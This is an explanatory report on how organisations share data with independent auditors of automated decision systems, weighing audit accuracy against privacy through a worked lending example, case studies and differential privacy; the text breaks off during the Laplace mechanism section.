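# Sharing data for independent algorithm audits: which practices keep audits accurate and protect privacy, and which mislead auditors

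## What an outside audit measures and what privacy protects

An algorithm audit examines an automated decision system so that the organisation running it can be held to account. Such systems score loan applications, rank job candidates and advise on parole. Auditors often ask whether one group of people fares worse than another. *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) gives the example of a UK Home Office visa-processing system that turned out to be biased against applicants of certain nationalities. To detect such bias, the auditor needs data on which group each person belongs to, what the system decided and, for some purposes, what happened afterwards.

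The organisation usually holds that data, and much of it is private, so it often gives the auditor less than the full records. It may share totals, blurred or artificial records, or a sample, or it may only let the auditor run an analysis on the organisation's computers. Each option gives the people in the data some protection but also changes what the auditor can find out, and some can lead even a careful auditor to the wrong conclusion.

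### Who counts as an outside auditor

Writers on auditing use "third-party" in two ways. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the older convention. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer checks whether a supplier has kept to a contract. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body is hired to do the audit, and the audited company may pay for it. The paper's example is Facebook, which hired the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. This convention leaves out the journalists, academics and campaigners who uncovered many of the best-known cases of algorithmic bias.

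More recent work on algorithms tends to classify auditors by whether they have a contract with the organisation they audit. Birhane and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call anyone with such a contractual relationship an internal auditor, including the "independent auditors" of the EU's Digital Services Act. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) separates internal auditors, external auditors hired by the organisation, and third-party auditors, whom it does not hire. Regulators, journalists and non-profits can belong to the last group. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, follow the same usage, which is the useful one for questions about access to data. In this usage, a third-party audit is an evaluation of an algorithm by someone who neither works for the organisation that runs it (the audited organisation) nor has a contract with it.

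Many audits that go by that name do not meet this standard. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a protocol for grading auditors' independence, most third-party algorithm audits today are done by a separate firm that the audited organisation pays. Payment can compromise the result. Raji and colleagues cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit for the hiring-software company HireVue, where the client's control over publication made the reporting of the auditors' findings unclear.

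A hired auditor can write access to records into the contract. Outsiders have no such contract, and Birhane and colleagues observe that they typically struggle to get the information a thorough investigation needs. The information they do get comes mostly on the audited organisation's terms.

### Measuring a disparity

For example, a lender might use an algorithm to decide the 10,000 loan applications it receives in a year. Group A submits 8,000 applications, and the algorithm approves 4,800 of them (60%). Group B submits 2,000, and the algorithm approves 900 (45%). The characteristic that distinguishes the groups, such as sex or race, is called the protected attribute.

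These counts are enough for two measures. The selection-rate gap, which statisticians also call statistical parity difference or demographic parity, is the difference between the two rates of favourable decisions:

selection-rate gap = 4,800/8,000 − 900/2,000 = 0.60 − 0.45 = 15 percentage points

The disparate impact ratio divides the lower rate by the higher:

disparate impact ratio = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

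How serious a disparity looks can depend on whether an auditor measures the difference between approval rates or their ratio. Rates of 95% and 80% are 15 percentage points apart, and so are rates of 20% and 5%. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is a mild 0.84 in the first case but 0.25 in the second.

Under US hiring guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as a sign of adverse impact. Auditors elsewhere have borrowed this threshold as a rule of thumb. The lender's ratio of 0.75 is below it.

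The rule's official standing has weakened. In June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, had violated the Constitution with its guidelines on disparate impact, which is liability for unequal outcomes without proof of intent. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC's plan to withdraw the guidelines has since gone to the White House for review. In lending, a federal rule in force since 21 July 2026 removes the corresponding "effects test" from the main credit regulation, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that lenders can still be liable for disparate impact in home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and in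 other credit under some state laws. These changes don't affect how adverse impact is calculated. The National Law Review notes that adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method, separate from the legal theories that use it.

Neither measure takes account of whether the decisions were right. Perhaps applicants in group A really were more likely to repay. To check, an auditor needs ground truth, the recorded real outcome against which to compare each prediction, and a confusion matrix, which counts right and wrong predictions of each kind. Suppose for a moment that someone knew which of the 10,000 applicants would have repaid:

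| | Group A, would repay | Group A, would default | Group B, would repay | Group B, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 4,200 | 600 | 780 | 120 |
| Rejected | 1,400 | 1,800 | 420 | 680 |

An approval here is a "positive" prediction. The true positive rate is the share of good borrowers the lender approves, and the false positive rate is the share of bad borrowers it approves. Average odds difference is the mean of the gaps between groups in these two rates.

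| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Difference | Needs ground truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approved / all applicants | 60% | 45% | 15 points | No |
| True positive rate | approved and would repay / all who would repay | 75% | 65% | 10 points | Yes |
| False positive rate | approved and would default / all who would default | 25% | 15% | 10 points | Yes |
| Average odds difference | ½ × (gap in true positive rate + gap in false positive rate) | | | 10 points | Yes |

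In this invented case, group B repays less often than group A (60% against 70%), which accounts for part of the 15-point gap in approvals. But a good borrower in group B is still 10 percentage points less likely to get the loan than a good borrower in group A. The auditor could not have learned this from the selection rates alone.

Zaccour and colleagues subtract the better-off group's rate from the worse-off group's, so a disparity like the lender's comes out negative. A positive prediction can be unfavorable, as in a parole system, where it marks someone as a likely reoffender. Average odds difference can hide disparities because gaps in opposite directions cancel. A true positive rate 10 points higher for group A and a false positive rate 10 points lower would average out to zero.

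The larger difficulty with ground truth in lending is that a lender learns whether the people it approved repaid, but never whether the people it rejected would have, so the bottom row of the confusion matrix stays empty. From the top row, an auditor could work out that 12.5% of borrowers in group A and 13.3% in group B defaulted, which looks like even treatment, but could not see the 420 applicants in group B who would have repaid but were turned away. The selection-rate gap is a narrower measure, but as Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, it requires no true outcomes, so the auditor needs only each applicant's group and the lender's decision.

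### How far a sample can stray

The gap is exactly 15 points for these 10,000 applicants. Usually, though, the auditor wants to know about the algorithm, which will go on to decide other people's applications. For that purpose, even the complete file is only a sample, and another year's applicants would have produced a slightly different gap. Sampling error is the chance difference between the gap in one sample and the long-run gap.

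Its usual size follows from the approval rates and the group sizes. With p for a group's approval rate and n for its number of records, the 95% margin on the gap is

margin = 1.96 × √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ]

For the complete file this gives 1.96 × √(0.24/8,000 + 0.2475/2,000), or about 2.4 points. An interval extending 2.4 points on either side of the estimate would contain the true gap in about 95 of 100 such draws. The second term under the root is about four times the first, so most of the uncertainty comes from group B, because it is smaller.

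Now suppose the lender shares only some of the records, and picks them honestly at random.

| Records shared | From group A / group B | 95% margin on the gap | Chance that the 95% interval includes zero | Chance that the estimate shows the gap reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 8,000 / 2,000 | 2.4 points | practically none | practically none |
| 500, with equal numbers | 250 / 250 | 9 points | about 1 in 13 | about 1 in 3,000 |
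| 500, at random | about 400 / 100 | 11 points | about 1 in 4 | about 1 in 300 |
| 100, at random | about 80 / 20 | 24 points | about 3 in 4 | about 1 in 9 |

With 100 records, about one sample in nine would wrongly show group B doing better, when it actually does worse. With 500 records, the auditor can be nearly certain which group does worse, but not by how much. A typical result would put the gap between 4 and 26 points.

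Taking 250 records from each group narrows the margin without using more records overall. Singh and colleagues derive the best split, which allots records in proportion to how much the measure varies within each group. For the lender, that is 49.6% from group A and 50.4% from group B, so equal numbers are nearly optimal. They warn that this won't be true for every measure. Someone, normally the audited organisation, also has to know each applicant's group before drawing the sample.

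The same tutorial gives a formula for the number of records an audit needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the lender's gap at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 340 records split evenly between the groups, or about 540 drawn at random. Smaller gaps require far more records. If group B's approval rate were 55%, leaving a gap of 5 points, the auditor would need about nine times as many, roughly 3,060 split evenly or 4,800 drawn at random.

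Measures that depend on ground truth need even more records, because each uses only some of them. A random 500 from the lender would contain about 60 people in group B who would have repaid, and the true positive rate for that group would depend on those 60. In Singh and colleagues' example of an income-prediction model, testing for a gap in true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many records as testing for a gap in selection rates. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits can be reproduced, compares true positive rates by race in hospital data using 43 readmissions in one group and 31 in the other. The margin formula is doubtful at such sizes because it assumes that estimates follow a bell curve. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) criticises earlier work on combined groups, such as women of one ethnicity, for relying on that assumption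 with no alternative for small samples.

On the complete file, the lender's disparate impact ratio is 0.75, with a 95% interval of about 0.71 to 0.79, so the lender clearly fails the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 0.8. On a random sample of 500 records, the interval widens to about 0.60 to 0.94, and an even split narrows it only to 0.63 to 0.89. An auditor with 500 records can therefore usually show that group B does worse but still be unable to say whether the lender passes or fails.

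Such verdicts can also change with a model's numerical settings. *Same Model, Different People* recomputed pass-or-fail verdicts while changing only those settings. Six of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the 0.05 threshold changed, while none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did. The study did not test this difference for statistical significance because the verdicts share records. Even so, readers need to see the interval when an auditor reports a "pass". *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) makes the same case, citing earlier studies in which conclusions about fairness flipped under ordinary sampling fluctuation.

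### Bias, and three ways to be wrong

More records reduce sampling error, but halving the margin takes four times as many. Bias is an error that pushes the result in one direction however many records there are. Suppose that 300 of the 1,100 rejected applications from group B never reach the auditor, perhaps because the lender deleted incomplete files. Group B's approval rate now appears to be 900/1,700, or 53%. The gap shrinks to 7 points, the ratio rises to 0.88, and the lender passes the four-fifths rule. The auditor correctly calculates a margin of under 3 points from the remaining 9,700 records, but that margin accounts only for sampling error, not for the missing applications.

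Singh and colleagues list several sources of bias that a larger dataset would not remove. The people in the dataset may differ from the people the algorithm decides about. Those who decline to take part may differ systematically from those who agree. The outcome the auditor records may also differ from the one the algorithm was built to predict. Privacy protections can add either bias or sampling error, and an auditor needs to know which, because a wider margin of error adequately accounts only for sampling error.

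An audit can miss a gap that exists (a missed disparity), find a gap that doesn't exist (a false alarm), or find a gap against the wrong group (a reversed finding). Zaccour and colleagues call these type 2, type 1 and reverse errors, and identify them by comparing the 95% interval from degraded data with the interval from good data.

How often each occurs depends a good deal on how the auditor reads the numbers. If a lender treats both groups alike, their approval rates in a random sample of 100 will still differ by more than 10 points about two times in five, so an auditor who treats the sample gap as the true gap will raise many false alarms. An auditor who reports a gap only when the interval excludes zero will raise a false alarm about one time in 20.

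An auditor who reports a disparity only when the confidence interval excludes zero would miss the original lender's 15-point disparity in about three out of four samples of 100. Chance alone would make the auditor report a disparity in the wrong direction in fewer than one sample in a thousand, whereas the estimate itself points the wrong way in one sample in nine. In simulations by Zaccour and colleagues with a true gap of 7 points, the estimate had the wrong sign in about a quarter of samples of 500. The rule does not protect against bias, because the interval can exclude zero on the wrong side if enough rejected applicants from group B are missing.

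The three errors also harm different people. A false alarm harms the audited organisation, which has a strong reason to contest it and the full records to do so. A missed disparity harms the applicants in group B, who have neither. Zaccour and colleagues warn that an organisation can supply poor data, take credit for its openness and still hide its disparities.

### What there is to protect

The 10,000 people in the file have a competing interest, because its release can harm them. Data privacy specialists call the ways this can happen "disclosures" and distinguish three kinds, which *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* defines (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026).

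Identity disclosure occurs when someone correctly connects a person with that person's record. Suppose the lender's file has no names but gives postcode, year of birth and occupation. A neighbour knows that the only dentist on the street is 61. If only one row fits, the neighbour has found the dentist's record and can read the rest of it.

Attribute disclosure occurs when someone learns a characteristic of a person, whether or not they find that person's record. If three rows fit the dentist and the lender rejected all three, the neighbour learns that the dentist was rejected without knowing which row is the dentist's. Someone can also re-identify a record without any attribute disclosure if the record contains nothing confidential, as Domingo-Ferrer (2025) explains in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*

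Membership disclosure means learning that a person is in the data. The dentist's presence in the lender's complete file reveals that the dentist applied for a loan, which may be harmless. If the lender had shared a file of only rejected applicants, membership would also reveal the rejection. Domingo-Ferrer gives a similar example of a dataset in which everyone has the same disease.

Opinions differ on how to rank the three kinds of disclosure. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that attribute disclosure is the most critical, and that the other two breach privacy only if they lead to it. This seems about right for audit data, because the harm comes from others learning which group a person belongs to and what the algorithm decided about them.

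The neighbour in these examples never needed a name. Names, email addresses and identification numbers are direct identifiers, which are the easy ones to remove. Postcode, birth year and occupation are quasi-identifiers, details that do not name anyone but can single a person out in combination. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives an example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Many people on a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, so neither description picks anyone out, but only one person in a black suit is walking a dog.

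In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, replacing each user's identifier with a pseudonym. Journalists still identified a woman from the content of her searches, as d'Entremont and colleagues recount.

AOL pseudonymised its data, and the lender would do the same by replacing each name with a code. The records remain personal data as long as the lender or anyone else can connect the codes to people again. SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025) reports that the EDPB restated this position in January 2025. Anonymous data, by contrast, does not relate to anyone identifiable, though the EDPB accepts a likelihood of identification that is insignificant in reality.

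Whether data is anonymous can also depend on who holds it. The lender's coded file might be anonymous for a university group that has no realistic way to identify the people in it, while the lender, which has the key, must keep treating it as personal data. Outside auditors may face a stricter assessment than most recipients, because journalists do many of these audits and the EDPB names investigative journalists among those whose skill at identifying people may have to be considered.

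d'Entremont and colleagues express the overall risk as a product: the probability that someone attempts a disclosure (or stumbles into one), multiplied by the probability that it then succeeds. An organisation can reduce the second factor by changing the data, for instance by blurring ages or leaving out postcodes. It can reduce the first by controlling who gets in and what they may do there. For an auditor the choice matters a great deal, because controls on access can leave the figures intact and changes to the data often do not.

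Audit data deserves this attention more than most business records because it links a protected attribute to a decision about a person. Someone's loan application is a minor fact on its own, and colleagues may already know that person's ethnicity. A file that lists people by race and records whom the lender turned down is much more sensitive, and often it would not exist without the audit. Airbnb's anti-discrimination team had this problem when it set out to measure whether hosts accept guests they perceive as black less often than guests they perceive as white, which is a selection-rate gap. The team needed data on perceived race, so the company arranged for an outside partner to assign a perceived race to guests' photos and first names, as Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022) describe in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*.

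Even the decisions in such a file can identify people. In the team's example, each row holds a guest's perceived race and their numbers of acceptances and rejections. If only one guest had one acceptance and two rejections, anyone who knew those numbers could find the row and learn that guest's perceived race. The team therefore treated every column except perceived race as a quasi-identifier. It focused on preventing disclosure at scale, reasoning that someone who wanted to target a few guests by race could look at their profile photos. It also counted wrong identifications as a danger, since a person mistaken for a member of a targeted group can suffer the same harm.

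An audit can report its finding without exposing anyone. The lender's 45% approval rate for group B describes how it treats the group. A reader who sees that rate will think a given applicant from the group more likely to have been refused, but would draw the same conclusion about someone who never applied. The EDPB proposes a test along these lines, which is to remove one person's record, recompute the result, and check whether the same inference about that person still follows. It does for the lender, because group B's approval rate is 900/1,999, or 45.02%, without one rejected applicant and 899/1,999, or 44.97%, without one approved applicant. The inference can change when the group is small. In a branch office where three people from group B applied and one got a loan, removing the approved applicant's record lowers the approval rate from one third to zero.

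## Group totals: what tables can and cannot show

The simplest thing an organisation can give an auditor is a table of totals. The lender would provide one confusion matrix for group A and one for group B, which together contain eight numbers and no record of any individual applicant. Zaccour and colleagues rate this form of access highly for both accuracy and privacy. Totals reveal little about any one person, although exact totals from overlapping tables can reveal individual details. The usual remedy is to add random noise to the totals.

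The auditor can calculate several measures from the eight counts. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is (4,200 + 1,800)/8,000 = 75% for group A and (780 + 680)/2,000 = 73% for group B. A lender that published only these two percentages would seem to treat the groups almost alike, although good borrowers in group B are 10 percentage points less likely to get a loan. The auditor can also calculate a margin of error from the counts, but not from the percentages alone.

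A real lender doesn't know whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it could supply only the numbers approved and rejected in each group. Auditors can still use those numbers to calculate the selection-rate gap and the disparate impact ratio.

The auditor can no longer regroup people. Totals by race can't be turned into totals by age, or by race and sex together, so someone has to choose the groups in advance. Zaccour and colleagues want organisations to consult independent researchers and others about that choice. The auditor also can't look for causes, because the table omits the incomes, debts and postcodes the algorithm may have relied on.

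The auditor also cannot check how the lender made the totals. Suppose the table doesn't show that 150 of the 900 approvals in group B were offers of a smaller loan than the applicant wanted, while group A had no such offers. If only full approvals count, group B's rate is 37.5% and the disparate impact ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.63.

Zaccour and colleagues conclude that such tables are suitable for routine public release as a first diagnosis, but should not replace access to individual records.

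### A gap that vanishes when the table is split

The lender offers small loans and mortgages. Splitting its totals by product gives a very different picture:

| | Group A approved | Group A rate | Group B approved | Group B rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 4,200 of 6,000 | 70% | 525 of 750 | 70% |
| Mortgages | 600 of 2,000 | 30% | 375 of 1,250 | 30% |
| All applications | 4,800 of 8,000 | 60% | 900 of 2,000 | 45% |

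Within each product, the lender approves both groups at the same rate. The 15-point gap arises because 75% of group A's applications are for small loans, which are easier to get, against 37.5% of group B's. Multiplying the difference in product mix by the difference in approval rates gives the whole gap:

(75% − 37.5%) × (70% − 30%) = 15 percentage points

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox: a pattern in the totals disappears, or even reverses, in every subgroup.

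The split largely clears the lender if applicants chose their own product and the lender has a sound reason to be stricter about mortgages. But if group B's small-loan applicants were better risks than group A's, equal approval rates would mean that the lender held group B to a higher standard. Auditors would need a confusion matrix for each group and product to check this.

Splitting the totals by product doesn't clear the lender if the lender influenced who applied for what. Suppose group B originally wanted the same mix of products as group A, 1,500 small loans and 500 mortgages, but staff persuaded 750 of the people who wanted small loans to apply for mortgages instead. At the lender's usual rates, the original mix would have produced 1,050 + 150 = 1,200 approvals. The steering left group B with 300 fewer approvals, but an auditor who compares approval rates only within products will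 find nothing wrong.

The table is identical whether applicants chose freely or the lender steered them. To tell the difference, the auditor needs to know what people first asked for and what the lender then offered. More generally, splitting a table by something the organisation can influence may hide the discrimination the auditor is looking for.

### Equal totals that hide a gap

Splitting the totals by product can also reveal a disparity. Suppose the lender approved 1,200 of group B's 2,000 applications, so that both groups had an approval rate of 60%. The lender might have approved 1,152 of group B's 1,800 small-loan applications (64%) and 48 of its 200 mortgage applications (24%). Group A's rates are still 70% and 30%, so group B is 6 points behind on both products. The overall rates are equal because a larger share of group B's applications were for small loans, which the lender approves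 more often.

A gap can also affect only part of a group. Here is another way for both groups to reach 60%:

| | Men approved | Women approved | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2,400 of 4,000 (60%) | 2,400 of 4,000 (60%) | 60% |
| Group B | 750 of 1,000 (75%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 60% |
| Both groups | 3,150 of 5,000 (63%) | 2,850 of 5,000 (57%) | 60% |

The lender passes the four-fifths rule both by group, with a disparate impact ratio of 1.0, and by sex, with a ratio of 0.90. Only a table that combines group and sex shows that women in group B get loans at 0.60 times the rate of men in group B. An auditor with individual records could check this combination at any time, but an auditor with only totals would see it only if they had requested that table.

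Asking for every possible combination isn't a good solution because each further split leaves fewer people in each cell, which widens the margins of error and makes individuals easier to identify.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit analysis

A Dutch case shows how much an auditor can establish from selection rates alone if it can divide people into groups itself. The benefits office of the Dutch tax authority had harshly pursued parents it suspected of childcare-benefit fraud. It used a risk classification model, an algorithm that scored applications and selected some for manual checks. Dozens of parents complained of discrimination to the national human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens. The institute demanded the office's data and published its analysis in 2022 as *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*.

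Zaccour and colleagues cite the case as an audit based solely on confusion matrices that compared gender groups. The institute's own account is different. Its staff analysed a record for every recipient, 527,838 people in 2014 and 664,036 in 2018, on the tax authority's premises and laptops. They compared people of foreign origin with people of Dutch origin. The records showed whom the office had selected for checks, but not who had really committed fraud, so the institute had no ground truth and could not have built a confusion matrix. It compared selection rates:

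| Share selected for checks | Dutch origin | Foreign origin | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model, 2014 | 0.33% | 2.69% | 8.39 |
| Risk classification model, 2018 | 0.16% | 0.91% | 5.74 |
| All methods together, 2014 | 11.03% | 21.38% | 2.19 |
| All methods together, 2018 | 18.33% | 23.02% | 1.33 |

A group's odds are the number of people selected divided by the number not selected, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. The institute describes an odds ratio of 2.19 as one group being selected 2.19 times more often. That is nearly right when selection is rare, but it exaggerates the difference when selection is common. Here the groups' selection rates were 21.38% and 11.03%, so one was selected only 1.94 times as often as the other.

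The institute then divided the 2014 recipients by type of childcare, by sex and by number of children, an analysis similar to the lender's split by product. People of foreign origin were still more likely to face checks in every subgroup, with odds ratios between 1.75 and 2.77. The institute took this as a preliminary sign that these characteristics did not explain the gap. It did not report a similar split by income, so income remained a possible explanation.

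This was enough for a legal finding because European case law allows statistics to support a presumption of indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others. The difference must be either considerable or smaller but persistent, and the reason for it doesn't matter at that stage. According to the institute's summary, *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, the burden of proof therefore passed to the tax authority, which had to justify its conduct in each parent's case. The statistics did not establish that the tax authority had discriminated against any particular parent, or that anyone had intended to.

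### New York City's published ratios

Under New York City's Local Law 144, the public sees only totals. The law covers automated employment decision tools, software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers who use such a tool must get an independent bias audit every year and post the results. The auditor works under contract, so this is not a third-party audit, but outsiders can use the published figures.

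The main figure is the impact ratio, a disparate impact ratio that compares each category's selection rate with the highest one. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* lists the required categories: sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The combinations would show the ratio of 0.60 for women in group B. Auditors often apply the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

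Some tools give candidates a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the city's 2023 rules replace the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample. But few employers interview half of their applicants, and the gap between groups can be much larger among the top scorers. For example, if two equally large groups have scores that follow bell curves a quarter of a standard deviation apart, the impact ratio is 0.82 at the median but about 0.64 among the top tenth of candidates.

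The same rules let an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Pooling can hide one employer's disparity. Suppose ten employers each have 500 applicants from each group and select 40% of group A. Nine of them also select 40% of group B, while the tenth selects 20%. The tenth employer's ratio is 0.50, but the pooled ratio is 0.95, and all ten may post the pooled ratio. Pooling can also create a disparity where no employer has one. If the lender's two products were two employers, each would have a ratio of 1.0, but their pooled ratio would be 0.75.

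An auditor may use test data if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. The published summary must then explain why the auditor used test data and how they obtained it. The resulting ratios measure how the tool treats the test candidates, who may differ from the employer's actual applicants.

An auditor may also leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. A percentage is a poor threshold because the reliability of a rate depends on the number of people. Two percent of a file of 500 applicants is 10 people, too few for a reliable rate, but 2% of 10,000 is 200. An auditor could therefore leave a category of 190 people out of the larger file's ratios. If the employer selected 30% of that category and 60% of a much larger one, the margin of error on the 30-point gap would be under 7 points. The omission does limited harm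 if the employer follows the rules, since the summary must still give the excluded category's size and selection rate, and readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

Many employers may not follow these rules. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's consumer and worker protection department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The department received only two complaints in two years, and staff correctly routed three of the 12 test calls that auditors made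 to the city's complaint line.

The department had particular trouble with employers who posted no audit or did not disclose that they used AI, according to a notice from the Comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The department has accepted most of the recommendations. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still cited the Comptroller's findings as evidence of significant gaps in enforcement.

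Even when a posting is complete, readers must rely on the employer and its auditor. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that no mechanism exists to verify the published figures.

### When the agreed statistic decides the verdict

Accurate totals can still mislead if they count the wrong thing. In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Justice Department over discrimination in the delivery of housing ads. Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which adjusts an ad's bids in Meta's auctions so that the ad's audience better matches the people eligible to see it. The settlement specified the statistic for judging the system's success. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined that choice from outside the company in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*.

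The statistic counts impressions, meaning the number of times Meta shows an ad. It compares each group's share of the ad's impressions with that group's share of all recent ad impressions among eligible users:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, and 40% of an ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%.

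Imana and colleagues point out that if an ad is shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, its variance by gender is zero when measured by impressions. When measured by people reached, the audience is 99% male and the variance is 49%, so they recommend counting people.

The settlement also sets targets for the share of ads with low variance. For example, 81% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions must have a variance by estimated race of no more than 10%. An ad with a thousand impressions counts as much as one with a million. To estimate the possible effect, Imana and colleagues took about 33,000 political ads from Meta's public library. If Meta exempted the largest 19% of those ads, 79% of all impressions would be exempt from the limit, compared with about 19% if it chose the ads at random. The researchers don't show that Meta uses this loophole in the terms.

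They also tested the system by running 36 pairs of ads. Both ads in a pair had the same content and budget, but only one was labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on. In the 18 pairs that measured race, variance was always above 10% without the system and always below 10% with it. The system worked by the agreed statistic. But the ads with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons using a hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less. Splitting the budget equally between groups reached more people than Meta's system did, so the loss was avoidable.

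The settlement provides for an outside reviewer, currently the consultancy Guidehouse, which Meta pays. Every four months Meta sends it impression totals for each ad, and the reviewer recalculates the variance and checks it against the targets. This would catch arithmetic mistakes. But the reviewer has no access to Meta's internal data and runs no test ads, so it can do little to check the totals. It also gets no cost information, so it can't see who pays for the lower variance.

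### What an adequate table must state

An auditor who can get only totals should settle their contents before the organisation produces them. For the lender, an adequate table would state the following:

| Item | What the lender should state |
|---|---|
| Unit | Whether the table counts applications or people, and how many people applied more than once |
| Favourable decision | What counts as an approval, with offers of smaller loans listed separately |
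| Group definitions | The categories, who assigned people to them and how, and how many people have no recorded category |
| Counts | Numbers approved and rejected, not just percentages, for each group and each agreed combination of groups, split by product |
| Period | The dates covered, and any change to the algorithm between them |
| Exclusions | How many applications the lender left out and why, by group and by decision |
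| Source | Whether the figures come from this lender alone, from real applicants or test data, and with or without added noise |

The period matters for the same reason as the product. If the lender replaced its algorithm in July and more of group B applied while the stricter algorithm was in use, the annual totals would show a gap that neither algorithm produced.

Auditors need the number of excluded records for each group and decision because they can't correct for the exclusions with only an overall total. In the earlier example, an auditor who knew that the 300 missing applications were rejections from group B could add them back. If the lender says only that it dropped 300 incomplete files, the auditor can't tell whether the omission matters.

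## Totals with random noise added

Exact totals can expose a person when someone compares two of them. Suppose the lender publishes group B's approvals as 900 of 2,000, then deletes the dentist's record at the dentist's request. The updated table shows 900 of 1,999. Approvals haven't changed, so the lender must have rejected the dentist. The same subtraction works on overlapping tables, such as one for a whole town and another for everyone outside the dentist's street.

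Fairness measures can leak personal information in the same way. Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022), in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, consider an arrangement common in finance. The developers of a lending algorithm cannot see applicants' race, but a compliance team can, and the developers may ask it for the selection-rate gap of any algorithm they are considering. A developer who wants to know the dentist's group could submit an algorithm that approves only the dentist. If the dentist is in group A, the gap is 1/8,000 in favour of A. If not, it is 1/2,000 in favour of B. That algorithm would look suspicious, but the developer could learn the same thing by comparing the gaps of two ordinary algorithms that differ only in their decision on the dentist.

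With enough queries, the developer can work out everyone's group, because each exact gap gives one linear equation in the unknown group memberships. This generally takes about as many algorithms as there are people, but far fewer when one group is small. Hamman and colleagues note that the same problem arises when an outside auditor holds the group labels and reports results to the organisation. By answering repeated requests for exact gaps, the auditor could unintentionally reveal who belongs to which group.

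### Differential privacy and the Laplace mechanism

Random noise can hide the contribution of any one person. The standard way to decide how much noise is enough is differential privacy. A randomised procedure M satisfies it at level ε (epsilon) if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

One person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.105, so someone who thought it 50% likely that the dentist's record was in the file could be at most 52.5% sure after seeing the result. At ε = 1, the limit is 73%.

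Kao and Reiter (2025), in *Interval Estimation for Binomial Proportions Under Differential Privacy*, report that researchers recommend epsilon values of around one or less, but that organisations often use larger ones. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, cite Apple's reported values of 4 and 8. At 8, an observer could become up to 99.97% sure, so the limit offers little protection.

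*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) explains that the guarantee compares a world with one person's data to a world without it. The lender can still reveal group B's approval rate, as it can under the EDPB's test.

For counts, the usual method is the Laplace mechanism. Adding or removing one applicant changes one count in the lender's table by one. The lender therefore adds to each count a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and sharply peaked at zero:

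noisy count = true count + Laplace noise of scale 1/ε

The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 14 at ε = 0.1 and 1.4 at ε = 1. At ε = 0.1, half the draws fall within 7 of zero, and about one in 20 falls more than 30 from zero.

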